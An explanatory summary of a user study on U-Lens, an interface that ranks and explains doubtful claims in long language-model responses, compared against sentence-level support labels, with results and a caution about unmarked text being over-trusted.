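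A long response can contain more doubtful claims than anyone has time to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read such responses. The readers had doubts about single words, whole passages and the links between facts. They didn't want to investigate every doubt and asked to see the most doubtful parts first. They preferred to look up names and dates but to ask the model about vague statements.

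Mei and colleagues then built an interface, also called U-Lens, that ranks the doubtful parts, explains what might be wrong with each one and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both and could make up to five checks per response.

| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
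| Time for the task, in minutes | 22.3 | 28.8 |
| Correct verdicts on the checked text | 72.5% | 62.5% |

People wasted far fewer checks with U-Lens, finished sooner and found the work less demanding. The difference in correct verdicts could be due to chance. Nearly every check with U-Lens went to text that contained an error, but people still reached the wrong verdict more than a quarter of the time, so finding the right claim to check didn't guarantee a correct verdict. The study can't show which feature helped most, because U-Lens added the ranking, the explanations and the finer division of the text at once.

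Six of the 18 people also worried that the ranking broke up their reading or made them overlook unmarked text, and one said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. *SpanUQ* warns that readers may assume someone has verified the unmarked parts. The risk is greatest for mistakes that resampling misses because the model repeats them every time.

An estimate for the unmarked text as a whole could correct that impression. If 15 unmarked claims each have a 0.95 chance of being true, the expected number of errors is 0.75. If the claims are independent, there is a 54% chance of at least one error.
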